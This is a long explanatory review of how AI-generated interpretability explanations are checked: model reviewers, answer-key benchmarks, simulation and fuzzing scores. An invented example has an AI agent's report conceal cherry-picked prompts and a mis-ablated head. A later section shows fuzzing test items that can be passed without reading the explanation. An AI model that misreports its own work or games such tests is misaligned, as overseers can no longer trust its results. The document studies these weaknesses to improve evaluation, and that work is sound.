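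Reviewers saw both versions of each plan and had to choose the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. But someone reviewing a real paper has no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, on a sample of 1,000 pairs, it gave the sound version the higher average score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even this test is lenient, because a model could give both plans high scores and still count as right.

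When explaining their wrong choices, the models often named the relevant problem but dismissed it because the flawed plan followed common practice, disclosed the problem or gave more detail than the sound one. The models did substantially better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. This suggests that a reviewer of mechanistic claims should get specific questions, such as whether the ablation baseline suits the claim, instead of a general request to judge soundness.

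The percentages should be read with some caution because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, which lowers the scores. They also estimate, from checks by people with graduate training in machine learning, that about 14% of the pairs do not contain a clear and consequential flaw. The checkers considered the altered plan a legitimate alternative in many of the disputed pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable judgments.

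### Scores and useful comments

Many automated reviewers also give a paper an overall score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences and compared their ratings with human reviewers' ratings, mostly on a scale from 1 to 10. Most models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, averaging 1.5 to 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did at two of the three conferences. Most models also expressed more confidence than the human reviewers did.

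Li and colleagues report that models overrate weaker papers in particular, which is harder to correct for than a constant inflation of all scores. But part of that gap would probably also appear with a second group of human reviewers. A paper with low scores has often had harsh reviewers as well as real faults, so a second group will tend to score it higher.

The models also criticised different things from people. GPT-5.4 devoted a share of its criticisms to clarity that was 15 percentage points smaller than people's. Several models commented more on reproducibility than people did, and the gap was largest for GPT-4.1-mini, at 13 points. This difference may not be a drawback for judging faithfulness, because clarity has little to do with whether head 9.9 copies names, and a complaint that a report omits its ablation method could be very useful.

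*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of such comments, held at the AI conference AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to its human reviews. The system checked each paper in several stages, used tools to run code and search the web, and cost less than $1 per paper.

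In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2) and for thoroughness (by 0.48). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. These answers support using AI reviews alongside human ones. They are weaker evidence that the reviews are accurate, because respondents volunteered, knew which reviews came from the AI system, and reported impressions, and an author can find a criticism convincing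 even if it is wrong.

High scores from models are even weaker evidence, because model reviewers have accepted fabricated papers with no experiments behind them (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*).

### What the text leaves open

Better models will find more of the errors that a paper reveals. But a report of a badly run experiment can read exactly like a report of a well-run one, and then no reader can tell them apart. Bayes' rule shows why:

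odds of a bad experiment after reading = odds before reading × P(text | run badly) / P(text | run well)

Suppose one in five reports describes a badly run experiment, so the odds of a bad experiment are 1 to 4. If good and bad experiments are equally likely to produce a given text, reading it leaves the odds at 1 to 4. A more capable reviewer would reach the same odds, because the text contains no further information about how the experiment went.

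The text often does contain a clue. Suppose half of the reports on bad experiments fail to say how the researchers chose their prompts, compared with a quarter of the reports on good ones. The omission doubles the odds that the experiment is bad to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. That is a good reason to ask the researchers for the missing detail, but not to conclude that they did something wrong. The clue is also easy to remove. If every writer learns to add "we sampled the prompts at random", whether or not it is true, the sentence no longer distinguishes good experiments from bad ones.

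Some faults in how researchers ran an experiment leave strong traces in the paper. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models read a published paper on recognising gestures for drone rescues. From the paper alone, they independently identified data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. This was a single case, however, and in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a model that read only the papers written by automated research systems detected four kinds of flaw at close to the chance rate. It did much better with the logs and code. One of the four flaws was selecting results after the fact, which a reader can hardly detect without comparing the reported results with the full set.

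The recall figures for models exclude most flaws of this sort. Xi and colleagues instructed their models to plant only errors that a reader could detect from the text. Ebadian and colleagues discarded pairs whose flaw was not apparent from the material shown, and Zhang and Abernethy left out papers withdrawn for bugs in code or unreliable raw data. These rules are sensible for a test of reading, but they mean the results measure recall only on visible flaws. Nobody has measured what share of the flaws in mechanistic papers is invisible in the text, but if it were half, a reviewer with 60% recall on visible flaws would catch only 30% of all flaws.

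### A short report on head 9.9

Suppose an AI agent studies GPT-2 small and submits this invented report:

> We tested whether head 9.9 copies names. We used 20 prompts that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. At the last word, the head's attention to the other name averaged 0.71 (standard deviation 0.08). When we ablated the head, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell from 3.4 to 3.1, or 19%. Head 9.9 therefore copies names, and GPT-2 small cannot complete these sentences without it.

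Suppose also that the report leaves out two things. The agent ran 200 prompts and kept the 20 with the highest attention to the right name. Its ablation code also counted layers and heads from one instead of zero, so it removed head 8.8 and left head 9.9 intact.

| Flaw | What a reader of the report could establish |
|---|---|
| The percentage is wrong | The fall is 9%, not 19% |
| The conclusion about necessity is too strong | Most of the gap remained after the ablation |
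| Attention doesn't demonstrate copying | The report has no measurement of what the head writes |
| The ablation method is missing | The baseline could be zero, an average or something else |
| The agent chose favourable prompts | The sample is small, but not that the agent selected it |
| The code ablated the wrong head | Nothing |

Current models are fairly good at finding slips like the wrong percentage. The conclusion about necessity would be wrong even if the fall were 19%, because the model would still prefer the right name by a wide margin. A reader can see this from the numbers, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model reviewer may not act on it.

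A reviewer should ask for the missing copying test and ablation method rather than judge the claim false. It might accept the claim because it remembers that Wang and colleagues found copying in head 9.9, but it would then be relying on their experiment instead of the agent's.

Selecting favorable prompts is harder to detect, and the report's statistics make it look less likely. If attention across all 200 prompts averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.20 and followed a bell curve, the top 20 would average about 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Reporting only those 20 roughly doubles the average and makes the head appear more consistent. A reviewer who assumed that the prompts were a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.75, well above the true average. The reviewer could ask how the agent chose the prompts, but would then have to trust the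 answer.

The report contains no sign of the indexing error. A careful reviewer would correct the percentage, delete the claim that GPT-2 small needs the head, and propose a more modest claim: "Ablating head 9.9 reduces the gap by about 9%." That sentence agrees with every number in the report, even though the agent never ablated head 9.9.

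## Grading an explanation against a known answer

A grader that already has the right answer can catch a wrong conclusion even when the error behind it leaves no trace in the report. It only has to decide whether a new explanation means the same thing as the reference explanation, which is easier than judging the new one from scratch. But it can also pass a correct conclusion that the experiment doesn't support. The invented report on head 9.9 concluded that the head copies names, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. A grader using their account as its answer key would pass that claim, even though the agent had ablated a different head.

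Researchers can get an answer key either by building a network to contain an algorithm they have chosen or by using explanations that other people have published.

### Networks built around a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network GPT-2 small belongs to. One example program, frac_prevs, outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr assigns the program's two steps to two components. An MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, writes 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages those values over all positions so far. Because the program specifies what each component does, it serves as the answer key for grading explanations of the network.

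Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to fit their variables into fewer dimensions. A compressed network that sorted numbers was still nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed network had switched to a different encoding of where each number should go, so the program no longer described it exactly.

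In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch to follow such programs. Their method relies on activation patching. For example, the program normally outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 for the input "x a c". If its record of which tokens are "x" comes from the input "a a c" instead, the output becomes 0, 0, 0. The training makes the same replacement in the network by patching the MLP that is supposed to hold this record, and penalises any output other than 0, 0, 0.

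That penalty alone allows cheating, because components outside the intended circuit can do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched those components and penalised any change in the output:

total loss = ordinary error + error after patching a circuit component + w × error after patching any other component

In their 16 main networks, w was between 0.4 and 10. Training continued until the networks passed both patching tests on every validation input. The networks' weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's did.

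The answer key is itself open to some doubt. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with averages, only components in the circuit mattered. When they replaced them with zeros (zero ablation), some components outside it mattered too. They say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The result is probably due to the training, which stops components outside the circuit from making the output vary with the input but still lets them contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. So the key correctly identifies which components carry information about the input, but it would be wrong to conclude that the others do nothing.

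### AgenticInterpBench

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test explanations. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 163 components. They traced each component back to the program and wrote a reference explanation with one of five role tags and a short description. For example, in frac_prevs, the MLP is tagged "indicator" and the head is tagged "aggregator". They excluded networks built around the name-mover circuit because a model might remember the published account.

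Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives a network, some examples of its inputs and outputs, and a list of the components in the circuit. For each component in turn, it writes a hypothesis, then designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total. In one run on frac_prevs, it found that the MLP's output for "x" differed sharply from its output for other tokens. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x" and swapped the two outputs. The network then behaved almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had changed.

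Two model graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each description with the reference and score it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). They also mark the agent's description of the network's overall task as right or wrong. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two scores because they think crediting a false mechanism does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. Using the lower score also limits the effect of a grader's bias towards its own model's writing, but not the effect of mistakes that both graders make.

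Checking an explanation against the answer key can expose errors that a casual reader would miss. One agent wrote that the head in frac_prevs computes a running fraction by attending mostly to "x" tokens. This plausible description counted as partly right, because a head that gave extra weight to "x" tokens would overstate the fraction.

| Result with HyVE | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
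|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Qwen's 67% accuracy on the tags is barely better than guessing from the component's type, which the agent has access to. Three of the five tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. Always choosing the most common tag for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%.

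The task descriptions are also weaker evidence about mechanisms than one might hope. Under HyVE's instructions, the model should trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found, so a model that is good at guessing a function from examples can score well. To test how much the experiments contributed, Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage and graded the first hypothesis. Task accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points and description scores by 0.01 to 0.07, so the untested hypothesis scored nearly as well in some cases.

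They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly 77% of the time, the same as HyVE with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A grader that compares only the final answer with a key cannot distinguish those four cases from ones where the agent experimented carefully.

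### Agreement with and without a key

To check the model graders, Khan and colleagues had two graduate students rate some of the same outputs without knowing which model had produced them. The students also judged whether each validation plan was sound, meaning the proposed experiment would directly test the hypothesis. They could see the components' correct tags but had no reference for which plans were sound.

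The students first rated outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude, and later a smaller set from all four models. The table shows Cohen's kappa for both sets. For component descriptions and plans, which have three possible scores, Khan and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts twice as much as one between 1 and 2.

| Who is compared, and on what | First set (110 component-level outputs, 62 task-level outputs) | Four-model set (68 component-level outputs, 40 task-level outputs) |
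|---|---|---|
| Two humans, component descriptions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Two humans, task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two humans, validation plans | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Humans and models, component descriptions | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Humans and models, task descriptions | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Humans and models, validation plans | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The same two people agreed closely when they had a reference and much less when they didn't, so careless rating can't explain the difference. With a reference, they had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing, but to judge a plan they had to think of other hypotheses that would predict the same result. One plan for frac_prevs, for example, was to ablate the head and check whether the output changed in line with the fraction of "x" tokens. This would show that the head contributes to the output, but not whether it weights all tokens equally or favours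 "x". Two raters may therefore score the plan differently if only one of them thinks of the second possibility.

The lack of an answer key may not explain the whole gap. Kappa also depends on how varied the items are, and interpretability specialists might agree more than two graduate students with machine-learning experience. Still, the result is a strong reason to treat 0.76 as a measure of how well models recognise a match with a reference, not of how well they judge explanations in general.

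The last row also shows why agreement with humans is a poor standard here. On the first set, the models agreed with the humans about plans slightly better than the humans agreed with each other (0.48 against 0.46), but this is weak evidence of human-level judgement because the human ratings were inconsistent. Khan and colleagues decided not to use plan soundness as an official score, but they report that GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, with an average human rating of 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.24 for Claude. This ranking is fairly tentative because the ratings had a kappa of 0.37.

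### Published analyses as the key

Networks like GPT-2 small have no known program to check an explanation against, so researchers use published analyses instead. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits in four language models. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted by role into two to seven groups.

Haklay and colleagues' agent received 20 prompts and could patch activations, look at attention patterns and use the logit lens, a method that converts a component's output into scores for possible next tokens. It analysed each component separately, making about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. For comparison, they tried a one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation without running more experiments.

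GPT-5 judged both systems by matching each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. This test is easier to pass than one of whether the explanation is correct, because an explanation with false details can still be closer to the right description than to the others. One circuit, which compares years, has only two published groups, so a random match would be right half the time.

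Both systems did fairly well but rarely matched the published accounts perfectly, and the agent was not consistently better than the one-shot system. *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that an agent for explaining SAE features likewise only matched a simpler pipeline's scores. Either the extra experiments added little, or the scoring did not capture what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the scoring gave their agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences.

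Haklay and colleagues also found that some published answers were questionable. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so the team checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The label could still be right. A head usually has many earlier tokens to attend to, so 42% suggests a preference for the previous one, and the original label described the head's role in sentences about people giving things, not in text generally. But an explanation that said "this head sometimes attends to the previous token" might well be more accurate than the answer key, and a grader could mark it wrong.

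The case is stronger for a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. Its published analysis lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half the examples, and one did so in just 2%. Another head's output favoured a wrong object 66% of the time. The label may describe the heads' combined effect reasonably well, but it is a poor answer key for grading explanations of individual heads.

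### Answers the model remembers

Published analyses are also in language models' training data. Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit that contains head 9.9, without giving it any experimental results. It listed all three name movers by layer and head, along with most of the rest of the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate. It listed heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but left out 10.0, and it included head 7.6, which is not in the published circuit.

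An agent that has memorised the answer key can match it whatever its experiments show, and a judge that has memorised it could use it to fill gaps in a vague explanation. Both problems are hard to notice. Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and some were wrong despite what it had memorised.

Excluding circuits that a model can recite would not completely solve this. When asked about the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, Claude said it had no specific information, but then described a mechanism broadly like the published one, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads find the right box and copy its contents. There may be only a few sensible ways to do such a task, so an informed guess can match the known answer.

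Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by adding noise to the experimental results. For the circuit with head 9.9, they shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The systems received the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. Accuracy barely fell at moderate noise and dropped substantially only when α exceeded 0.7.

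This could mean that the systems relied on memory until the noise became overwhelming, or that much of the evidence survived the noise. Suppose a head gives the right name an attention weight of 0.8 and each of ten other tokens 0.02. At α = 0.7, the highest weight in a single prompt will usually be on a wrong token. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the wrong token changes too. Averaged over many prompts, the right name gets about 0.30 and every other token about 0.07, so a careful reader could still identify the name. At α = 0.9, the averages are 0.16 and 0.08, which would be much harder to tell apart from a few prompts.

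The drop at high noise shows that the systems' answers depended at least partly on the evidence, not just on memory of the published answer. It does not show how much memory helped when the evidence was clean, because a model may rely on memory only when the results agree with it. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing unfamiliar networks.

### Swapping weights instead of comparing texts

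Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that uses no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). Haklay and colleagues exchange each set separately and compare the network's predictions for the next token before and after:

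distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The subscript shows which weights were exchanged.

These distances make it possible to score a grouping of heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is:

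(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score approaches 1 when a head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and is negative when it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for each type of grouping. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups, calculated over the systems' runs.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Rank correlation |
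|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones in all five circuits, which is good evidence that the measure detects something real. But their scores are low, and for coloured objects the systems' groups did about as well. For names in Pythia-160M, the circuit that includes the doubtful previous-token head, the measure did not track agreement with the published groups at all. Either the published groups or the measure could be wrong there, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

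The measure also makes heads that contribute little look alike, because exchanging two of them will hardly change the output, whatever their roles. Redundancy could have a similar effect. The heads in GPT-2 small that compensate for ablated name movers might also compensate for exchanged weights.

The silhouette score depends only on how an agent groups the heads, so it can't show whether the agent's descriptions of those groups are correct. An agent could group heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and say that they all detect punctuation, and it would get the same score as if it had called them name movers. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it seems most useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent.

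### From built networks to natural ones

Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on one naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit that adds three numbers. The published analysis of the circuit did not give each component a role, so they ran interventions on 99 sums and wrote their own references for ten components. Three people judged the agent's descriptions against these references by majority vote.

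| Model running HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description and task scores on the built networks but was by far the worst here. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's errors are informative. Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components whose outputs appear to encode the answer but whose removal hardly affects accuracy, and Gemini often treated this kind of signal as a cause. In the built networks, every listed component affects the output by design, so that benchmark was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

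The same circuit shows how much an answer key for a natural network depends on the experiments behind it. Removing head 16.1 from the intact model appeared to do nothing. Once Khan and colleagues had disabled two other heads that carry the third number, removing head 16.1 reduced accuracy from 41% to 12%, so they labelled it a backup. Researchers who had stopped after the first test would have labelled it irrelevant, and a grader using their key would have failed an agent that correctly identified the head as a backup.

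A match with an answer key shows that two explanations mean the same thing, and current models are good at recognising this. The shared explanation is only as faithful as the key. If a published analysis is wrong about one attention head in five, a perfect grader will approve agents that repeat those mistakes and fail agents that correct them. Networks built to implement a known algorithm largely avoid this problem, but they are small and contain only one algorithm each. Lindner and colleagues call tests on these compiled networks "a minimum bar", which seems right. An agent that fails them is unlikely to succeed on a large language model, but Gemini's results show that an agent can do well on them and still fail elsewhere.

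Most explanations that people want to check have no answer key. Anthropic has taken a different approach with a system that investigates unexpected behaviour in its models. The company changes the prompts, measures what the model does and uses those results to test whether other tools can predict the effect of a change. It does not treat the system's written explanations as ground truth, even when they are compelling.

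## Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers can test an explanation of a feature against the feature's own activations. If a feature is labeled as responding to days of the week, they can run the network on new text and check whether the feature is active on "Wednesday". They don't need a published analysis of the feature to compare against, so they can score millions of explanations.

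### Simulation

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. (A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP.) Researchers later applied the same method, called simulation scoring, to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

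1. Run the network on a large body of text and record how active the neuron or feature is at each token.
2. Show a language model some of the texts on which it is active, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a simulator, a language model that predicts the activation at every token of other texts without seeing the real values.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

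The score is the Pearson correlation across all the tokens. If a is the real activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then:

r = sum of (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[sum of (a − ā)² × sum of (p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose the explanation is "days of the week", but the neuron is active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". The test text has six tokens.

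| | Closed | Wednesday | , | open | Thursday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (average 1) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction (average 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Real minus average | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prediction minus average | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Product | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The products add up to 12. The squares of the third row add up to 30 and those of the fourth to 12, so r = 12 / √(30 × 12), or about 0.63.

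Predicting 3 instead of 6 for "Wednesday" did not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The score dropped only because of "Thursday". The same wrong explanation would have scored a perfect 1 on the text "Closed Wednesday, open late."

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this work is unnecessary for SAE features, which are inactive nearly all the time. The most important thing to predict is whether a feature is active, so they had the model answer yes-or-no questions instead of predicting numbers.

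In detection, a model reads the explanation and a text and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A common score for both is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples answered "yes" + share of inactive examples answered "no")

The six tokens above give six such questions. The explanation gives the right answer for the one active token and for four of the five inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9. Answering "no" every time would be right for five of the six tokens, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

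The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature that is active on "the" only in legal documents might be labeled "the word 'the'". The label would do well in fuzzing, where the marks fall on "the" in the active examples and mostly on other words in the rest. It would do badly in detection, because nearly every text contains "the".

With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted texts on which the features were active. The human ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. That is fairly good agreement, but the human ratings, like the scores, covered only where a feature was active, so they provide no evidence about its effects.

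### Errors behind high scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations from OpenAI's collection. They drew these at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 in simulation, the top 0.6% of the collection. For each explanation, they collected sentences containing words it covered and sentences on which the neuron was active.

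When a sentence contained something the explanation covered, the neuron was active 64% of the time. The exceptions included a neuron labelled "days of the week" that was inactive on "Thursday" and one labelled "color-related words" that was inactive on "magenta". When the neuron was active, the explanation covered the reason only 50% of the time.

The high scores were possible because OpenAI used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the error would show up only if at least one of the five random texts contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

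Part of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard. They counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the explanation covered most of a neuron's strongest activity. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the most strongly activating examples are specific but often fail on weaker ones. Choosing examples from the whole range of activations helps, but it can make an explanation too broad. Weak activations do not account for the "Thursday" error, because the explanation predicted activity where there was none.

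Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations implied. For example, if certain neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how well explanations about the relevant concept scored, and intervened on the top ones.

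On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as the same number chosen at random, while neurons chosen for their observed activity on the relevant words had far more effect. So influential neurons existed, but using the explanations did not find them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that neurons are also a poor unit to explain. SAE features are partly an answer to that problem.

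### Meanings that depend on the data

Even a large sample of texts comes from a particular dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset researchers search for its strongest activations. Suppose a feature responds to any fixed appointment. Its strongest examples might all be weekdays in a collection of shop notices, and hearing dates in court records. A label based on either set of examples would predict activity well on more text of the same kind, so testing it on the original dataset would not reveal that it is too narrow.

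As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI themselves warned that their test can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures a correlate, and that a label may fail when the data change.

The choice of dataset also determines which features researchers can explain. In one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of web text. With a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 15%.

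### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations score worse for features of a network with random weights, as one might expect given that such a network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter and leave the model. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and answered the fuzzing questions.

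In many settings, the trained and random networks got similar scores, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The control, a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token appeared, even a repeated one, scored near chance.

The control helps explain the result, because even in a random network "Wednesday" produces a similar pattern every time it appears, and an SAE can assign a feature to that pattern. The label "the word 'Wednesday'" is then true and predicts the feature's activity well.

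Heap and colleagues measured how much each feature concentrates on single tokens by its entropy:

entropy = −sum of (q × log₂ q)

Here q is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature active only on "Wednesday" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on all seven weekdays has an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.8. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

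So the labels for random networks may be accurate, but a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same test on a randomised network for comparison. Their result may not hold for every kind of data. They cite an earlier study of chess in which SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones.

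### Test items that reveal the answer

Some tests can also be passed without the explanation. Neuronpedia is a public website that stores explanations of features and the results of scoring them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs from the site, which covered 500 randomly chosen features from one SAE for GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia cut these examples to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of the active examples the peak was on the ninth token, the centre, and the marks almost always included it. In the inactive examples, the software marked tokens at fixed positions that almost never included the centre. It also marked more tokens, an average of 3.6 per inactive example compared with 1.9 per active example. Anyone who knew this could answer without the explanation, by saying "yes" whenever the centre token was marked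 or by counting the marks.

| Test items | Rule that ignores the explanation | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Balanced accuracy of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Is the centre token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | How many tokens are marked? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | How many tokens are marked? | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The language models in the GPT-2 small runs were almost all Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, so newer models might do better.

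Neuronpedia does not store the marks behind these figures, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software and inferred which version the site had used. The marks on active examples, and the number of marks on inactive ones, follow from data the site stores. Only the positions of the marks on inactive examples depend on the inferred version. When Chen assumed random positions instead, the centre rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be luck. The result for the counting rule is firmer because it doesn't depend on those positions.

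The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, has a similar flaw. In examples that Chen built with it, the token with index 24 was marked in every inactive example but in only 4.3% of active ones. A judge that says "yes" only when that token is unmarked would therefore be right on 95.7% of active examples and all inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. Delphi also reused examples, so for every feature, ten of the 50 active test examples had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

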